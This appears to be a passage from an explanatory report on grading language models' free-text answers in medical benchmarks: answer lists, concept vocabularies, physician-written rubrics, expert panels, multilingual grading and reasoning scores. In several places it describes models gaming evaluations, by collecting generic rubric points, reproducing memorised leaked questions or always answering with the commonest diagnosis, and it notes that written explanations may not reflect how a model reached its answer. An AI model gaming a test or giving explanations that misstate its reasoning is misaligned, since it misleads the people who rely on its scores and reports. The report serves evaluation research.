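Equally defensible answers probably matter more in free text, where a model isn't limited to the listed options. The audit checked only whether the key was the best of those options, and some questions have a defensible answer that was not listed, such as transferrin saturation in the ferritin question. The count of 37 questions with an equally defensible alternative therefore probably understates the problem.

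### Accepting more than one answer

One remedy is to store a list of acceptable answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that clinicians write answer keys that allow for alternatives. Examiners already build such lists when they mark very-short-answer questions. A benchmark would need the same work for thousands of questions, and a program that followed the list strictly would still mark any correct answer missing from it as wrong.

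A concept vocabulary can supply the synonyms automatically. The Unified Medical Language System, maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, gives the different names of a concept a single code. A grading program could look up "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol", find the same code and accept either. It would grade the same answer the same way every time, at almost no cost. But abbreviations can be ambiguous ("MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis), and a treatment plan has no single code. The vocabulary can also show that transferrin saturation and ferritin are different concepts, but not whether transferrin saturation is a defensible answer.

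In BioASQ, a long-running competition in biomedical question answering, experts write the questions and reference answers, and the scoring depends on the kind of question. When a question calls for a short fact, a system can submit up to five answers in order of preference. It earns a full mark if the first answer is correct, half a mark if the first correct answer is second, a third of a mark if it is third, and so on. If the correct answer is ferritin, a system that ranks ferritin first and bone marrow biopsy second gets a full mark, while one that reverses them gets half.

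For longer answers in BioASQ, experts give separate scores for how much of the necessary information the answer contains, how much of its content is relevant, how repetitive it is and how well it reads. Experts can grade answers that a matcher cannot, but they have to read every new one.

### Rubric grading

Rubrics allow long answers to be graded without an expert reading each one. Physicians write a list of points that a response should or should not contain, and a model checks the response against it. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

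A small rubric in this style, for a patient who asks how to find out whether she is short of iron, might be:

- recommends a ferritin test (8 points)
- explains that inflammation can hide a deficiency (4 points)
- advises finding the cause of any deficiency (4 points)
- tells her to start high-dose iron without a test (−8 points)

A response that recommends a ferritin test and advises finding the cause, but also tells her to start high-dose iron immediately, gets 8 + 4 − 8 = 4 of the 16 available points, or 25%. A matcher that checks only for the word "ferritin" would have passed it.

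Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but because they passed 77% of everything they graded, random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.37.

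The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, was 0.709. Physicians' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. A grader that matches this level is not necessarily accurate, because it may be as unreliable as a single physician.

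Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why the physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. Under-specified questions therefore make grading harder with rubrics as well as with answer matching. Better-written questions should help, but not much, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

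Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

ClinConsensus consists of 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 combinations of response and criterion, and their agreement averaged a macro F1 of 0.772. GPT-5.1, the main grader, averaged 0.759 against the two groups. After training on physicians' verdicts, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 0.826, higher than the agreement between the two groups.

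GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians, which these averages do not show. It judged 36.9% of the criteria to be met, while the two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% to be met. A model's score could therefore rise by around 15 points if physicians did the grading. Rankings changed less. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with the trained Qwen model, four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

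It is also unclear what a rubric score measures. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria (34%). The eleven AI models in the main test met between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full benchmark, even with the stricter grader. This does not show that the models are better doctors, because a 30-item rubric rewards a response that mentions everything, and a doctor writing to a colleague or patient usually leaves out a good deal.

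Models can also earn points for generic behaviour. They met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as disclaimers and clear communication, but only 38.8% of those about a particular case's clinical content. To limit this, Zheng and colleagues report a second score that gives no credit to a response meeting fewer than 10 criteria. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% on this measure. Only about 1% of the responses that reached the threshold did so without any case-specific content.

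All 30 criteria carry equal weight, and ClinConsensus has no separate penalty for unsafe advice. A dangerous recommendation may therefore lower the score by no more than a missing lifestyle tip does. The negative points in HealthBench work better, but only if the physicians anticipated the dangerous advice when they wrote the rubric.

Most of the cost comes from writing the rubrics. Each ClinConsensus case took physicians 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty, and another 2 to 4 hours to review. The writing alone adds up to nearly 30,000 hours. Constructing the cases cost about 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case. Grading one model takes 75,000 verdicts, while answer matching takes one per question.

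### Expert panels

Panels of physicians are the usual standard for checking an automatic grader, but their agreement depends heavily on the task. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test based on obstetric and gynaecological patient records, three resident physicians checked 100 stored answers. All three gave the same verdict on 90 of them, and at least two did on 99. The researchers estimate that fewer than 5% of the benchmark's stored answers are clearly wrong. The physicians could see each stored answer while judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

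Agreement was much lower in *MamaReason* (2026), where two clinicians checked models' reasoning in 35 clinical cases for faults such as missed information and invented findings. For one of these faults, both clinicians flagged 7 cases, but another 13 were flagged by only one. The researchers had deliberately selected the cases, and many were difficult, so the clinicians would probably agree more often on a random sample. Still, a panel that reliably checks short answer keys may not reliably judge a page of reasoning.

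### Grading in other languages

A grader that works in English may not work in other languages. *HealMed* (August 2026) contains the same 1,000 medical items, including 400 free-text questions, in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed each translation. GPT-5.5 graded ten models' free-text answers from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with the reference answer, agreement with clinical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety.

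The models did much worse in some languages. The share of answers with an average score below 3 was 10.3% in English, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The decline was much smaller for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 across six languages with plentiful training text and 4.35 across Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

To check the grader, medical experts scored 45 of the same answers in each of three languages:

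| Language | Experts' average | GPT-5.5's average | Scores within one point (%) | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4 | 0.11 |

Concordance measures how closely two sets of scores match, with 1 for identical scores. In Japanese, the scores barely matched. The Japanese experts gave nearly everything high marks, which lowers concordance because it leaves little variation for a grader to reproduce. Different experts graded each language, so some of the difference between languages may come from the experts rather than from GPT-5.5. A larger problem is that nobody checked the grader in Swahili or Zulu, where the scores fell most. The models are probably worse in those languages, since the grader's output also listed many problems with terminology and fluency, but the size of the drop is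 uncertain.

Translation affects the grading too. *HealMed* compared five models' scores on the reviewed questions with their scores on the original machine translations. After adjustment for differences in English, the scores were lower on the reviewed version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though usually by only about a tenth of a point. The paper suggests that GPT-5.5 may favour the literal wording of machine translation. Clinical usage also differs between countries. Thai doctors keep many English terms because no standard Thai equivalent exists, so a grader that treated English words as errors would penalise answers that Thai doctors find natural.

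### The trade-offs

The table compares the main methods, with multiple choice for reference. Validity here means how well a score reflects the ability to give a good medical answer without help.

| Method | Validity | Grading error | Question types | Cost | Reproducibility | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Low, because the options help | Very low, apart from bad keys | Questions with good distractors | Very low | High | Low |
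| Answer matching with one reference | Good if there is only one answer | Low, but higher in medicine | Short answers | Low | High if the grader is stored | Good against crude tricks |
| List of accepted answers | Better where several answers are defensible | Misses unforeseen answers | Short answers | Moderate | High | Good |
| Concept vocabulary | Good for names only | Misreads abbreviations and phrases | Diseases, drugs, genes | Low | Very high | Good if only one answer is allowed |
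| Rubric with a model grader | Close to real advice, but rewards thoroughness | High, as it is between physicians | Advice, plans, explanations | High | Moderate, as graders differ in strictness | Moderate, because generic points add up |
| Expert scoring or panel | Highest | Low for short answers, high for reasoning | All | Highest | Low | Good |

These methods can be combined. A vocabulary could accept the obvious synonyms, a matcher could grade the remaining answers, and clinicians could review only those that match neither the reference nor a known wrong answer. That last group should contain most of the defensible alternatives.

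### Shortcuts that remain in free text

Even perfect grading would not show that a model had worked out its answer, because the model may have memorised it from a leaked question.

A model may also simply name the most common disease. If 60 of 100 anaemia cases in a test are due to iron deficiency, a program that always answers "iron deficiency" will score 60% without using any details of the cases. Reporting accuracy separately for each diagnosis would reveal this, because the program would score zero on all the others. Test-makers can also write pairs of cases that differ in one detail that changes the diagnosis, much like the contrast sets for multiple choice.

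Cues in the stem also remain. Whoever writes an exam case knows the answer and tends to include details that point to it. For example, a craving for ice is a textbook sign of iron deficiency. A model can link that phrase to the disease without considering the rest of the case, as students sometimes do with buzzwords. Recognising typical signs is part of medicine, but real patients also mention many things unrelated to their illness.

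Testoni and Calixto showed that an irrelevant detail can mislead a model. They added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation to each exam case and removed the answer options. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the sentence described the patient as homosexual and by 0.6 points when it described them as heterosexual. In one case, GPT-5.1 had correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. With the added sentence, it attributed the failure to HIV, although nothing in the case suggested an infection. The model had evidently relied on a stereotype, and its confidence remained high.

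### Grading the reasoning

Because a short answer can be right for the wrong reasons, some researchers grade the explanation too. For *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 500 difficult questions from public benchmarks, and medical experts wrote out the steps needed to answer each one. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the tested model's explanation supported each step, and the score is the share of steps supported.

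For the ferritin question, the steps might be that ferritin stores iron, its blood level falls when stores run low, and a healthy adult is unlikely to have inflammation that would hide the fall. A model that wrote "ferritin, because it carries oxygen in the blood" would pass answer matching but score zero on these steps.

When the grader had the experts' written steps, its scores for the twelve models' explanations had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with scores from human experts, compared with 0.01 to 0.27 when it didn't. Without the steps, it also gave every model a high average, from 0.82 to 0.91, while the human experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A reference is therefore at least as important for grading reasoning as for grading short answers. The choice of grader also mattered, since three small Llama models were far more lenient than the larger ones.

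Automatic grading took about 52 minutes and cost $0.80, while the experts needed about 62 hours. These figures leave out the time that experts spent writing the steps, which they have to do only once for each benchmark.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%, but the experts gave the best reasoning score, 0.76, to MedGemma 27B, which answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues found correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly sound reasoning, and they conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of medical reasoning.

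MedGemma's result also raises doubts about the reasoning score. An explanation can cover three quarters of the expected steps and still miss the one that decides the answer. A model that gives a brief explanation loses marks for steps it may have taken without writing down. In one case, the grader gave credit for a line of thought that the model later rejected. Even a perfect score would apply only to the written explanation, and the experiments on reasoning traces showed that this may not be how the model reached its answer.
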